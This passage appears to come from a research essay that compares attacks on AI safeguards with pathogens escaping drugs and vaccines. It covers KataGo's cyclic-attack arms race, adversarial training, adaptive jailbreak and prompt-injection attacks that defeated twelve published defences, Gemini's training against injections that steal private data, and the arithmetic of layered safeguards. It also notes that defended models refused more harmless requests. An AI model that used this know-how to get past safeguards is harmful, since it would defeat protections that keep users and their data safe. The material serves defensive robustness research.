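The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and confirmed that the next adversary won no games that way. It won instead with the cyclic attack, in which it got KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounded and captured the ring. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the adversary a win rate of 97.3% against the original program and 95.7% against the patched one, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, well above human level.

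The patch lasted, but it hardly helped KataGo win. It also didn't cause the cyclic weakness, since the unpatched program was just as vulnerable to it. This is a clear case of discovery, in which attackers had found the easiest weakness first and the patch gave them a reason to look for another.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from positions containing such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the main results. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues' earlier tests.

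| KataGo version | Training against known attacks | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against the 2022 version, never beat the defended program. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The 92% may not be comparable with the earlier 97%, because the paper does not state how much search was used for it. At 4,096 visits, the amount of search used for the 97% figure, the best adversary against the May 2024 version won 75% of its games. The defence therefore appears to have given some protection even against attackers who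 adapted.

The 8% figure compares the computing used to train the adversary with all the computing used to train the defended program, most of which went into learning ordinary Go. But the adversary's share also includes training the earlier adversaries it was built on. Fine-tuning the last adversary took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), less than 1% of the 41,511 used for the May 2024 version of the defended program. Attackers who could build on previous work therefore needed very little additional computing to beat the program again.

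Updates to KataGo reliably stopped the specific adversaries that prompted them. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two new adversaries. By May, one adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero. The second used a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The developer found that older versions misjudged the same positions, so this weakness had also existed before anyone exploited it.

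Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned several of the attacks from game records and beat KataGo without computer help, although one took him more than 20 attempts. People can therefore copy at least some techniques that programs find, so later attackers can easily reuse them even when the original search took a lot of computation.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mix of 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% ordinary games against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Finally, they played every adversary against every version of KataGo, which is in effect a time-shift test.

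With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo could usually beat all adversaries from earlier rounds, and adversaries could generally beat all earlier versions of KataGo. Old attacks did not start working again, which fits a directional arms race or discovery and is evidence against fluctuating selection.

The exceptions were the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight, which did poorly even against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary beat every version, so all of them were still vulnerable, and the three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

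Old attacks may also have failed to return because KataGo's training data still included games from every earlier round, so it had little opportunity to forget. The adversaries still beat older versions of KataGo, even though their data from one round dropped out during the next. Old attacks could return if a company patched a language model without keeping them in its training data.

The researchers tested whether the final KataGo was secure in general by training a new adversary from an early copy of the original, without letting it practise on the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The nine rounds therefore gave partial protection, mainly when KataGo searched deeply.

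The new adversary needed less than 5% of the final KataGo's computing, but this figure depends heavily on the comparison:

| Computing compared with the new adversary's 1,401 GPU-days | GPU-days | New adversary's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything behind the final KataGo | 28,296 | 5% |
| What the defence added, including the adversaries it trained on | about 6,600 | 21% |
| Training KataGo in the nine rounds | 282 | about 500% |

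The last row is good news for defenders. Teaching KataGo to resist an attack it had already seen took very little computing. Finding attacks to train on took far more, since the adversaries in the nine rounds used 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways to generate varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully secure.

### Was the cyclic weakness there all along?

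The Go results look like an arms race in the time-shift test, but other evidence strongly suggests that attackers were discovering weaknesses that already existed. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic attack also worked on other leading Go programs. Tseng and colleagues later built a Go program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and trained it without exposing it to the attacks. It was still vulnerable from early in training. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

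A later design combines the two kinds of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested it against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined design as more robust than the usual one but still vulnerable.

All nine adversaries in the repeated contest also used cyclic attacks, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. To a human these are all the same attack, and capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself is a simple answer to all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning that general answer. Its defence did extend a little beyond the attacks it trained on. Over the first four rounds it got better at resisting an adversary from outside the contest, but then it stopped improving.

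So attackers kept winning in Go largely because each patch fixed one version of a weakness and left the others open. That problem is narrower than an endless supply of new ideas for attacks, and a defender who found a way to teach the program to handle the weakness in general could solve much of it at once.

### Can the defender just keep retraining?

A developer can retrain a safeguard as often as it likes, whereas a virus's host cannot redesign its immune system in response to a new strain. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a test that automatically searches for prompt injections that get past a given defence. If a developer retrains a detector on the attacks the test found, the test repeats its search against the new detector. The paper argues that detecting malicious text is a losing strategy because the attacker can always respond to the latest detector.

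That argument holds for the test, where the attacker moves last by design, but only partly for real deployments. There, the developer can respond to the new attack too, so what matters is how long each side stays ahead.

Unlike many real attackers, the Go attackers could also run KataGo's network as often as they wanted, on any position, while it stayed fixed, and every game ended in a clear win or loss. Someone attacking a hosted language model may have to judge whether a long technical answer is correct, and the developer can change a filter or close the attacker's account in the meantime. Premise 3 therefore holds more fully in Go than for many attacks on AI services. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attack is under way.

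Not all contests between learning systems follow the Go pattern, either. Researchers often train game-playing programs against themselves, and *GARIP* (2026) found that this process cycles in some games but not in others. A method designed to stop the cycling helped in the games where it occurred. In *GPT-Red* (2026), attackers trained against one fixed language model got better at beating that model but worse at beating others, so new attacks may not work on old safeguards as reliably as they did in Go.

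One possible defence is to train against many different opponents from the start. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this in the fighting game Street Fighter. Most of the resulting programs were harder to exploit than one trained on the single-player game, but a new opponent still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

### Can attackers run out of weaknesses?

If attackers mostly discover existing weaknesses, the number of them matters a great deal. After the first cyclic attacks, the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had only a few blind spots or so many that someone could always train another successful adversary.

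Software engineers had a similar debate twenty years ago. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing software flaws makes products much safer. If a program has a great many flaws, fixing one barely lowers an attacker's chance of finding another, while announcing the flaw helps criminals attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Rescorla looked at flaws reported in several operating systems and found no clear sign that they were running out.

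Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put a lot of work into security, and found strong evidence that people were reporting flaws in the original code less and less often. But the decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws reported during the study.

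The two results are compatible, since patching could deplete flaws in a carefully maintained system and have little visible effect elsewhere. The OpenBSD result seems the better guide to what is possible, but it depends on old code staying in place for years, because new code brings new flaws. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and a new model may have its own weaknesses as well as those it shares with its predecessor. A developer may rarely keep the same model long enough to find most of its flaws. Patching might be more likely to deplete flaws in classifiers that stay in use across several models.

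It is also hard to say what counts as one weakness in a neural network. In ordinary code, a programmer can correct a faulty line and know that the fault is gone. KataGo had one cyclic weakness if we count the general idea, or a great many if we count each shape the program had to learn separately.

If new attacks took more and more effort to find, that would suggest they were running out, but the evidence from the nine rounds in Go is mixed. In the first two rounds, the researchers trained adversaries against KataGo at up to 1,024 visits. In rounds five to eight they reached at most 64, even though some of those rounds used more computing, which suggests that attacks were becoming harder to find. But the ninth adversary, which was trained for longer than most of the others, reached 512 visits and beat every version of KataGo that the contest had produced.

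## What training on known attacks protects against

KataGo's training on cyclic attacks largely fits Premise 2, that a patch stops the attacks that prompted it and little else. Adversarial training is a good way to test the premise more widely, because researchers have studied it for about a decade, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

### The mathematics of adversarial training

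A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Ordinary training shows the network an example, calculates how wrong its answer is (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this process. They trained image classifiers to solve a min-max problem:

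min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. In most of their experiments, S contained every change that altered no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

The inner maximum is the search for the worst attack. A program holds the parameters fixed, starts from a random allowed change to the image, and repeatedly adjusts that change in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If a step goes outside S, the program moves the change back to the nearest allowed one. The outer minimum is the model update. The program pairs the altered image with its correct label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Then it searches again, because the update may have moved the network's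 weak points.

If the loss is small even for the worst change in S, no attack in S works, including attacks that nobody has tried. This protection is much stronger than a patch for a list of known attacks. However, the formula doesn't cover changes outside S, because the search never considered them. The protection also depends on the inner search finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and got similar losses every time, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the search was thorough.

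The trained networks were much harder to fool than ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, the best network classified 89% of images correctly under the strongest attack in the tests. On small colour photographs, a harder task, the best network classified 46% correctly under attack, compared with 87% without an attack. The digit network's accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could make changes slightly larger than those in training.

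When Mądry and colleagues replaced the full inner search with a weaker one that took a single large step, the network learned to handle the narrow set of altered images this produced. It had no resistance to the full search and also did poorly on unaltered images. The network had overfit, meaning it had learned the peculiarities of its training examples instead of something that applies more widely.

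### Training against several kinds of attack

If training protects only within S, a developer could make S bigger. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using the same set of colour photographs. The table gives the share of images their networks classified correctly when the attacker could choose the more damaging option for each image.

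| Network trained on | Small changes to every pixel | Those, or larger changes to fewer pixels | Those, or rotating and shifting the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Both options in the column | not applicable | 61.1% | 65.7% |

A network that withstood one kind of attack failed almost completely when the attacker could also use a second kind. Training on both recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the resulting network reached only 61.1%, compared with 66.2% for a network that specialised in the harder of the two attacks. Training also took longer with each kind added, because the inner search has to run separately for each.

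Even after a network had trained on rotations and small pixel changes separately, an attacker who combined the two lowered its accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. The networks trained on two attacks also classified every attacked image in their training data correctly, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks had partly memorised those images.

The paper includes a proof that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. The proof uses a task with one strong clue to the right answer and many weak clues that are reliable only when added together. An attacker can reverse the combined weak clues by changing every clue slightly, or reverse the strong clue by making one big change, but neither attack does both. A classifier has to rely mainly on the strong clue or the weak ones, so no classifier can do better than guessing when its errors are averaged over the two attacks. This gives a reason why each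 addition to S might weaken protection elsewhere. But Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are far more complicated than this example, so the proof doesn't rule out a language model that resists many attacks at once.

### Why language is harder

S at least has a clear boundary for images, but nobody has found one for text, because an attacker can reword a request in any way, switch languages or spread the request over a long conversation.

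Searching for attacks during training is also harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Many researchers therefore use continuous adversarial training, which searches over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and takes far less computation than searching over text. But the changes it finds may not correspond to any real sentence, so only testing can show which real attacks the training covers.

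Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe two ways adversarial training can fall short. The search for attacks may miss the worst version of a given prompt, or the training prompts may cover too few of the ways people express harmful requests. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on the first problem and neglected the second. As a result, a model may resist elaborate machine-made attacks but still give in to a simple rephrasing of the request.

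### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The strongest evidence for Premise 2 is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker: programs based on gradients (which also guide the search in image attacks), programs based on reinforcement learning, programs that search with the help of a language model, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

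For each defence, the researchers chose the attacker they thought most likely to succeed and adapted it to that defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defences work by training a model on attacks. MetaSecAlign, which targets prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed test, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried. Other types of defence did little better. The attack success rate against two that only add instructions to the prompt rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%, and the most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks.

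Nasr and colleagues say the three trained defences failed because they trained on attacks prepared in advance, so the models learned to resist those examples but not attacks in general. In work on images, training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks, as in the min-max formula. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

Searching during training may not be enough for language, however. One of the 12 defences, a detector called Data Sentinel, used a min-max method, and the adaptive attack still defeated it, probably because its search had not covered the kind of attack the researchers later used. If so, the main problem is again the choice of S.

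The paper shows that these defences fail against a determined attacker, but not how much work they add. The automated attackers were deliberately given a lot of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times as much computing and one that made no difference could both have attack success rates above 90%. The human results also don't show how many participants a defence stopped. On the scenarios chosen for comparison, people succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%, but the 100% is for the participants collectively.

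The researchers mostly examined each defence on its own, but they report getting past combinations of detectors too, so adding more filters isn't an easy solution.

### Training Gemini against prompt injection

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections.

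The team first generated a wide variety of conversations in which the model used different tools and had access to private information. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that made the model try to leak that information. For each injection, the team created a better response, in which the model did what the user asked and ignored the injection. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs, and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

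In the first test, the team took 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on Gemini 2.5. The success rate dropped from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved five tools that were not in the adversarial training data. On this evidence, the training had generalised well.

In the second test, the automated attackers developed new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives their success rates at stealing a passport number through one tool that was in the adversarial training data and one that wasn't.

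| Tool | Automated attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

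The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker would use whichever method works best. Against the best method, training roughly halved the success rate for email and made almost no difference for the calendar. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had stopped after the first test.

Even the second test was easier than it could have been, because the same three attacking programs had produced the training data. Shi and colleagues say that training may also protect somewhat against other attack methods, but that nobody can measure how much while those methods are unknown.

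It is also hard to say how much of the change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways. It was generally more capable, which the team thinks made natural-sounding injections harder to defend against. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

Adversarial training did not noticeably harm the model's usefulness. Combined with a warning in the prompt against revealing private information, it reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that improvement probably came from the warning, which had reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without the new training. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may work less well against more complicated attacks than it did in their simple test. Their tests did not include the other safeguards in Google's products,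 and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 with newer models.

### When protection carries over

Training sometimes protects against attacks it did not include. Hu and colleagues compared several training methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, using five published attacks. The table shows the success rates of four of the attacks and the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the five worked. "Distributional training" is the method Hu and colleagues propose.

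| Test | Original model | Continuous adversarial training | Distributional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 8% |
| Best-of-N | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 32% |
| At least one attack works | 100% | 88% | 36% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 66% | 46% | 46% |

Continuous adversarial training never used any of these attacks, since it works on the model's internal numbers and not on text. Yet it cut the success rates of two of them to nearly zero and more than halved that of another, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Premise 2. But it did little against Inpainting, in which a separate language model generates varied, natural-looking prompts. Inpainting also succeeded 77% to 94% of the time against the other existing training methods in the comparison. Whether a method seems to generalise can therefore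 depend on which unseen attack researchers test.

Distributional training adds prompts from a generator of this kind to the training data and then runs the usual inner search on each one. It did much better against Inpainting, and on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, all five attacks together succeeded for only 18% of requests. The test was limited because the same generator supplied prompts for both training and testing. The model did generalise to new harmful requests, but this was not a new family of attack.

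A model trained only on the generator's prompts, without the inner search, had a failure rate of 23% against Inpainting and 88% against Best-of-N. Adding the inner search reduced the Best-of-N rate to zero. Each part of the training mainly protected against attacks that resembled its own examples, and the combination worked well because it covered both kinds.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far results in training can differ from results in use. If the generator's prompts differ from the real distribution by at most ε on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the loss never exceeds M, the average losses in training and in use differ by at most 2*M*ε. A generator that matches real prompts more closely therefore gives a tighter bound. But the bound covers only the average loss, and an attacker can look for rare prompts that barely affect it.

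The added protection also made the model less useful. It answered 46% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 66%, and on Qwen2.5 the figure fell from 75% to 46%. Gemini seems to have avoided such a loss, but its developers checked general performance and did not report how often it answered requests of this kind. Some of the apparent generalisation in smaller models may just be a greater tendency to refuse.

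Larger models may generalise better. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models of many sizes in rounds, each time generating new attacks against the latest version. Models of every size that trained on a strong attack also resisted a different, weaker one. When the researchers moved the attacker's text slightly within the prompt, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the opposite end, no model's protection carried over reliably. Most of the tasks were simple classification, such as spotting spam, and the largest model in these tests had about 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Current models might cope with bigger changes, but this trend alone isn't enough to assume so.

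Other encouraging results come from weaker tests. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, trained a separate guard model on examples of two attacks against one language model, then tested it on five attacks and seven language models. On Qwen-7B, attacks succeeded 40% to 59% of the time without the guard and at most 8% of the time with it, even for the three types of attack it had not trained on. However, the researchers had developed these attacks against unprotected models and didn't adjust them to the guard. Google's first Gemini test had the same flaw and made the model look much safer than it was.

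### Training a model to reason about its rules

A model that recognises attacks by their form may miss a new form, whereas a model that works out what a request is really asking for might not. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training based on this idea. OpenAI gave a model its written safety rules along with various requests and had it reason about which rules applied. It then removed the rules from these examples and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to recall the rules without seeing them. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a second model that could read the rules scored the answers. (Some developers use written rules to train separate classifiers as well.)

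In one of OpenAI's examples, the model uncovers a disguised request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, checks the relevant rule and refuses. The same reasoning would work equally well for many other disguises. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that the training generalised strongly to situations it didn't cover, but the announcement gives no figures for this, and its jailbreak results come from a standard public test.

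Later work suggests that rules alone may not be enough. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) gave models a small amount of training in safety reasoning, using only plain harmful requests, then tested them on three well-known attacks absent from the training data and on a collection of nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. The models were less robust on the large collection, and adding more training examples of the same kind made little difference. The paper concludes that training in safety reasoning also needs to include attacks. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026) still treated it as an important question whether models can reason robustly about safety in varied and adversarial situations.

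Premise 2 is therefore too strong. Adversarial training often stops attacks that resemble those in training, and sometimes stops ones that look quite different to a person. But developers can't yet predict which unseen attacks it will stop, and the protection has usually shrunk once attackers could adapt. A few uncovered families of attacks may be enough for an attacker who needs only one technique.

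### Overfitting and immune imprinting

Immune systems can also become too closely fitted to the first strains they encounter. In 1960, the virologist Thomas Francis described how people's influenza antibodies tended to react most strongly to strains from their childhood. He called this "original antigenic sin", and most researchers now call it immune imprinting. When a person later encounters a related strain, memory cells from the earlier infection respond faster than new cells can. The response therefore concentrates on epitopes that the old and new strains share, and the body may produce fewer antibodies against those that have changed.

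This can leave a whole age group vulnerable. In 2014, Susanne Linderman, Scott Hensley and colleagues studied why the previous winter's H1N1 influenza had made so many middle-aged adults ill. They found that many people in this age group, probably because of the strains they had encountered when young, had antibodies focused on a region of the virus that had since changed.

Researchers have seen a similar effect with SARS-CoV-2. In 2022, Catherine Reynolds and colleagues found that among people in Britain who had received three vaccine doses, an Omicron infection boosted immunity in those who had never been infected before, but not in those who had caught the original strain. Imprinting can fade, though. In 2024, Ayijiang Yisimayi and colleagues reported that repeated Omicron infections largely overcame the imprint of vaccines based on the original strain and led people to produce many antibodies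 specific to Omicron.

Overfitting in adversarial training looks much the same from the outside. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples from a single-step attack, and it fitted those examples closely but failed against a stronger attack. In both cases, early success depends on a feature that the next attack may not have.

First exposure can also broaden protection. In 2016, Katelyn Gostic and colleagues analysed all known human cases of H5N1 and H7N9 bird flu. People whose first influenza infection probably came from a virus in the same broad group had about 75% protection against severe illness, even though they had never been exposed to the bird viruses. The first virus a person catches therefore affects which unfamiliar strains they can resist, much as continuous adversarial training helped Llama 3 against Best-of-N but hardly at all against Inpainting.

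Imprinting, though, depends on the order of exposures, because old memory cells compete with new ones, whereas overfitting depends mainly on how narrow the training data are and can happen even if a model sees all its examples in random order. When order does matter for neural networks, later training often overwrites earlier training, which is the opposite of imprinting. To test for true imprinting, a developer could train one model on an old attack and then a new one, train a second model on the new attack only, and check whether the first learned the new attack less well.

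The comparison is also limited because vaccine designers can't return a person's immune system to its state before the first infection, whereas a developer can load a copy of the model saved before the adversarial training and start again with a wider range of attacks. This takes computing time and requires repeating the safety tests, but it removes any effect of the order of the original training. It doesn't solve overfitting by itself, because training the saved copy on the same narrow set of attacks would probably produce the same weakness.

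## What makes escape difficult

Premise 4 of the arms-race argument holds only if a variant that gets through still does what the attacker wants. That depends partly on how much the attack had to change. If one small change is enough, the attack probably keeps most of its usefulness. If it takes several unlikely changes at once, few variants will get through, and those few may be much less useful to the attacker.

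### Why drugs fail sooner than vaccines

Biologists have decades of good data on what makes it hard for pathogens to escape drugs and vaccines. Kennedy and Read compared how soon resistance appeared to each. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Viruses can respond just as fast, and resistance to influenza and herpes drugs appeared within a few years of their approval. Most human vaccines, by contrast, have kept working for decades. Smallpox died out without ever producing a strain that could spread among vaccinated people. Apart from influenza, Kennedy and Read discuss only three human vaccines to which resistance has evolved, and all three still prevented a great deal of disease afterwards.

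Pathogens evolve resistance to vaccines less often than to drugs. Some researchers attribute this partly to timing, since vaccines act before a pathogen has multiplied, and partly to the number of targets. A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, so a single mutation may be enough to defeat it. A vaccine usually prepares the immune system to attack several epitopes (the parts of a pathogen that the immune system recognizes), often on several proteins. If the pathogen changes one epitope, antibodies against the others still work.

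Laboratory results support the point that escape is harder when immunity has several targets. Measles and polio viruses can escape a single antibody, yet the vaccines against both have remained effective. These viruses can evidently change one epitope (the site an antibody binds to), but not enough epitopes at once to escape the vaccines. Influenza viruses also evolve resistance to one antibody much more readily than to several together.

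Some vaccines have failed because one mutation was enough to defeat them. Protection from the hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on one small region of one protein, and any of several single mutations can let the virus escape. Having many targets helps little if one mutation can defeat them all. A vaccine for farmed fish of the salmon family had many targets, but one mutation in the bacterium defeated several of them because they relied on the same pathway. This happened separately in four lineages.

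Kennedy and Read acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between drugs and vaccines. Developers may have given up on vaccines against fast-changing pathogens, in which case the vaccines in use are the ones that were most likely to last anyway. Kennedy and Read also explained the known failures after the fact, and this kind of argument is more convincing if it can be used to predict failures.

Kennedy and Read (2020) warned in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* that many candidate vaccines targeted the same viral protein, spike, so a variant that escaped one might escape others. A year later, the Omicron variant substantially weakened all the widely used vaccines' protection against infection, although protection against severe illness declined less.

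### Three HIV drugs at once

Doctors can make drug resistance harder to evolve by giving several drugs together. When patients took only one of the early HIV drugs, resistance appeared in nearly all of them within six months. Three-drug treatment began in 1995. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) explains why doctors expected it to prevent resistance altogether. Each of the three drugs can shrink the virus population on its own. A mutation that defeats one type of drug doesn't help against the other types, so a virus with that mutation still dwindles. To grow, it would need several mutations at once, which is extremely unlikely even for a virus that mutates as fast as HIV.

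Three-drug treatment turned HIV from a fatal illness into a chronic one, but resistance still evolved more often than this reasoning predicts. In a trial of one early combination, 79 of 327 patients (24%) had resistant virus within two years. In 35 of those patients, the virus resisted only one of the three drugs, which should not have been enough for it to grow. It resisted all three in only eight patients. Resistance seems to have evolved one drug at a time, usually in the same order.

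Feder and colleagues consider two explanations. Drug levels fall between doses or when a patient stops treatment for a while, and some drugs don't reach every part of the body equally well. At those times or in those places, the virus may face only one effective drug, and a single mutation is enough to help it. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* suggests another possibility, that a single mutation may often be enough even when all three drugs are present, and that combinations work mainly by shrinking the virus population, which leaves fewer viruses to mutate.

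A doctor who multiplies the odds of resistance to each drug will overestimate the barrier to resistance unless every drug acts on every variant. Multiplying the odds of bypassing each AI safeguard likewise requires every safeguard to act on every attack, and often they don't. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, add no protection against requests about drugs.

### Antibody treatments for COVID-19

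Antibody treatments allow a more direct comparison between one target and two. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised bamlanivimab, a single antibody, and REGEN-COV, a pair of antibodies. It revoked bamlanivimab's authorisation in April 2021 because resistant variants had become common. REGEN-COV lasted until January 2022, when the FDA restricted it because it was unlikely to work against Omicron.

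The pair lasted fourteen months, almost three times as long, but that is still much closer to how long drugs have lasted than to how long vaccines have. Its two antibodies bind at separate sites, but these were less independent than they looked because both are in the same region of the spike protein, where Omicron had many changes.

These treatments probably did little to cause their own failure, because few infected people received them. The resistant variants most likely spread because they transmitted better or escaped the immunity that people already had. Similarly, a safeguard can fail because a technique that attackers developed against another company's model happens to work on it too.

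### Why measles has not escaped

The measles vaccine has lasted even though the virus makes copying errors about as often as influenza does. *Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* (Greaney, Welsh and Bloom, 2021) discusses experiments by Muñoz-Alía and colleagues that help explain why. Muñoz-Alía's team changed the epitopes on one of the virus's two main surface proteins, singly and then in combination. The mixture of antibodies in blood serum kept working well until at least five epitopes had changed. Even then, antibodies against the other surface protein could still stop the virus. In influenza, by contrast, a single mutation can make a person's antibodies ten times less effective.

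*Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (Clark and Sinn, 2026) puts the virus's error rate at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per genome site each time it copies itself. Even at the higher rate, five particular errors would occur together about once in 10²⁰ copies. The virus could in principle collect the changes one at a time, as HIV does with drug resistance. But the first few changes barely help it avoid antibodies, so natural selection favors them only weakly.

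Escape is also difficult because some of the epitopes overlap the parts of the protein that attach to human cells. When Muñoz-Alía's team changed enough epitopes for the virus to avoid the antibodies, it could no longer attach to one or both of the molecules it uses to enter cells.

The vaccine's record is consistent with these experiments. Beaty and Lee (2016), in *Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus*, note that all the vaccine strains belong to one genetic group but protect against every known group. Clark and Sinn report that nobody has found a measles virus that escapes the vaccine. During the large 2025 outbreak in the United States, the World Health Organization saw no evidence that the vaccine had become less effective.

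Frank and Bush (2007), in *Barriers to antigenic escape by pathogens*, had suggested that measles faces a trade-off between reproducing quickly and being able to change its epitopes. Kennedy and Read doubted that this was enough to explain why measles had not escaped the vaccine. They reasoned that once vaccination was eliminating measles from whole regions, a slower virus that could escape should have had the advantage. The later experiments suggest that no such virus took over because the changes it needed were very unlikely to occur together and very damaging to the virus.

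### The arithmetic of a barrier

The same reasoning applies to layers of AI safeguards. Suppose each of three safeguards lets through one attack variant in 1,000. If the safeguards fail independently, one variant in a billion gets past all three (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that one variant in 100,000 exploits a weakness that all three safeguards share. Such variants are a hundred times rarer than those that defeat a given safeguard, but they make escape 10,000 times more likely than the one-in-a-billion estimate. The table shows what happens as a developer adds safeguards.

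| Number of safeguards | Variants that escape if failures are independent | Variants that escape if 1 in 100,000 exploits a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 4, if the fourth lacks the shared weakness | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 100 million |

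When safeguards share a weakness, the second helps a great deal, the third hardly at all, and a fourth is almost useless. A fourth safeguard without that weakness, however, reduces escapes about a thousandfold. It would be worth adding even if it were much less reliable than the others and missed one variant in ten, because it would still cut escapes to about one in a million.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

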